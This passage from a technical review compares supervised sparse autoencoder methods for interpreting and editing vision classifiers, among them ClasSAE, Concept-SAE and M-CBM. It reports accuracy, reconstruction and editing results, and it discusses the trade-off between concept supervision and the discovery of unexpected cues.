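Rao and colleagues repaired Waterbirds predictions with ordinary sparse autoencoder latents, and Joseph and colleagues did the same inside CLIP. Ding and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that earlier sparse autoencoders could not repair predictions in this way because they had no explicit concept scores. Explicit scores do make it easier to add a concept, since a score of 1 means "present" by design.

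They may also help a person decide which photographs to check. On CelebA, the concept scores were less certain on average when the vision model's prediction was wrong, at every layer tested. On ImageNet, the difference was smaller in most layers and reversed in the first layer of the vision transformer.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits things with an outline, such as beards and beaches, better than textures or abstract qualities. They also acknowledge that labelling errors can attach a concept to something the vision model does not represent. Editing such a concept might change the prediction through whatever the encoder learned instead.

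### Tying latents to classes

ClasSAE needs no concept list, only class labels. Stępień and colleagues train an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet, together with a table that assigns latents to classes. Let $p_i$ be close to 1 if latent $i$ is among the $k$ latents that the model selects for an image, and let $M_{ic}$ be close to 1 if the table assigns that latent to class $c$. The score

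$$s_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i\, M_{ic}$$

is then the share of the selected latents that belong to class $c$. If the model selects 380 latents and 190 of them belong to "lagoon", the score for "lagoon" is 0.5. Training raises the score of the true class relative to the others, which changes both the table and the latents themselves.

The result works as a classifier without a separate head. The variant that Stępień and colleagues recommend reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for the best ordinary autoencoder with a table added afterwards. However, the variant reconstructs CLIP's vectors less faithfully. It explained 91.0% of their variance, compared with 97.3% for an ordinary autoencoder that uses the same rule for keeping the largest activations.

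Stępień and colleagues tested editing with one probe for each of 50 classes. The score in the table is high if zeroing the latents most relevant to a class makes only that class's probe less accurate.

| Autoencoder | 20 latents zeroed | 200 latents | 600 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, keeps the largest activations | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| Ordinary, with a sparsity penalty | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
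| ClasSAE, recommended variant | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |

ClasSAE performs best when a program can edit hundreds of latents. But a person can edit only a few, and at 20 latents ClasSAE does far worse than either ordinary autoencoder. Stępień and colleagues explain that ClasSAE needs more latents to represent a class. Someone correcting predictions by hand therefore faces the split-concept problem on a larger scale.

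They also erased classes from a single classifier that covers all of ImageNet, by weakening each latent according to how strongly it was tied to the class. For comparison, they shuffled these strengths among the same latents. With the recommended variant, the real edit lowered accuracy on the erased class by 81.6 percentage points more than the shuffled one, and accuracy on the other classes fell by only 1.1 points. For the best ordinary autoencoder, the difference was 22.4 points. The assigned strengths clearly matter in ClasSAE, but this measure is hard to compare across autoencoders because the difference is zero whenever both edits erase the class completely.

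Low damage to other classes would be valuable in a correction tool, but erasing a class is a different task from correcting a mistake. The table also labels latents with classes rather than concepts, so a person would see only class names, like DN-CBM's "harbor", and could learn little from them about what caused a mistake.

Class labels could make background cues harder to remove. In the Waterbirds-100 training set, gulls and beaches both predict the Waterbird label perfectly. ClasSAE's objective would reward a latent that encodes either one or a mixture of the two, and would not encourage separate latents for each.

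### What supervision gives up

Sparse autoencoders appealed to researchers partly because nobody has to know in advance which concepts matter. This is most useful when a classifier relies on something unexpected. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat. Someone writing a concept list for keyboards would include keys, cables and desks, but probably not cats. With an unsupervised dictionary, "cat" could appear among the leading concepts for "keyboard", and the person could then see that the classifier was relying on cats.

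The five methods lose different amounts of the autoencoder's ability to discover concepts the user did not list. Kulkarni and colleagues keep 30,000 discovered latents beside the new units, though their pruning could delete the one that matters. Concept-SAE has only 36 free units for everything the user did not list, too few to separate many different concepts, although Ding and colleagues found some recognisable ones by searching manually. M-CBM keeps more of the discovery because the autoencoder proposes the concepts and the labels only refine them. It can still lose a concept if GPT-4.1 misnames the latent, since the new layer then learns what the name describes.

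An advantage of supervised concepts is that other people can check their values. For a supervised "beach" unit, they can collect photographs, label them and measure how often the unit is right. When the same test finds a mismatch for a sparse-autoencoder latent, it is unclear whether the latent or its name is wrong. But a unit that agrees well with labels may still respond poorly to edits, as Huang and colleagues' results suggest.

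Supervision would be cheapest if it came after discovery and covered only the concepts that a sparse head uses. Rao and colleagues' Waterbirds classifier uses ten, which would cost about $1.60 to name and label at De Santis and colleagues' rates. A person could first look at the original latents to find unexpected cues, then edit the labelled versions. The labelled versions would need a new head, whose weights could differ from the old head's, so an edit that worked on the original latents would need testing again.
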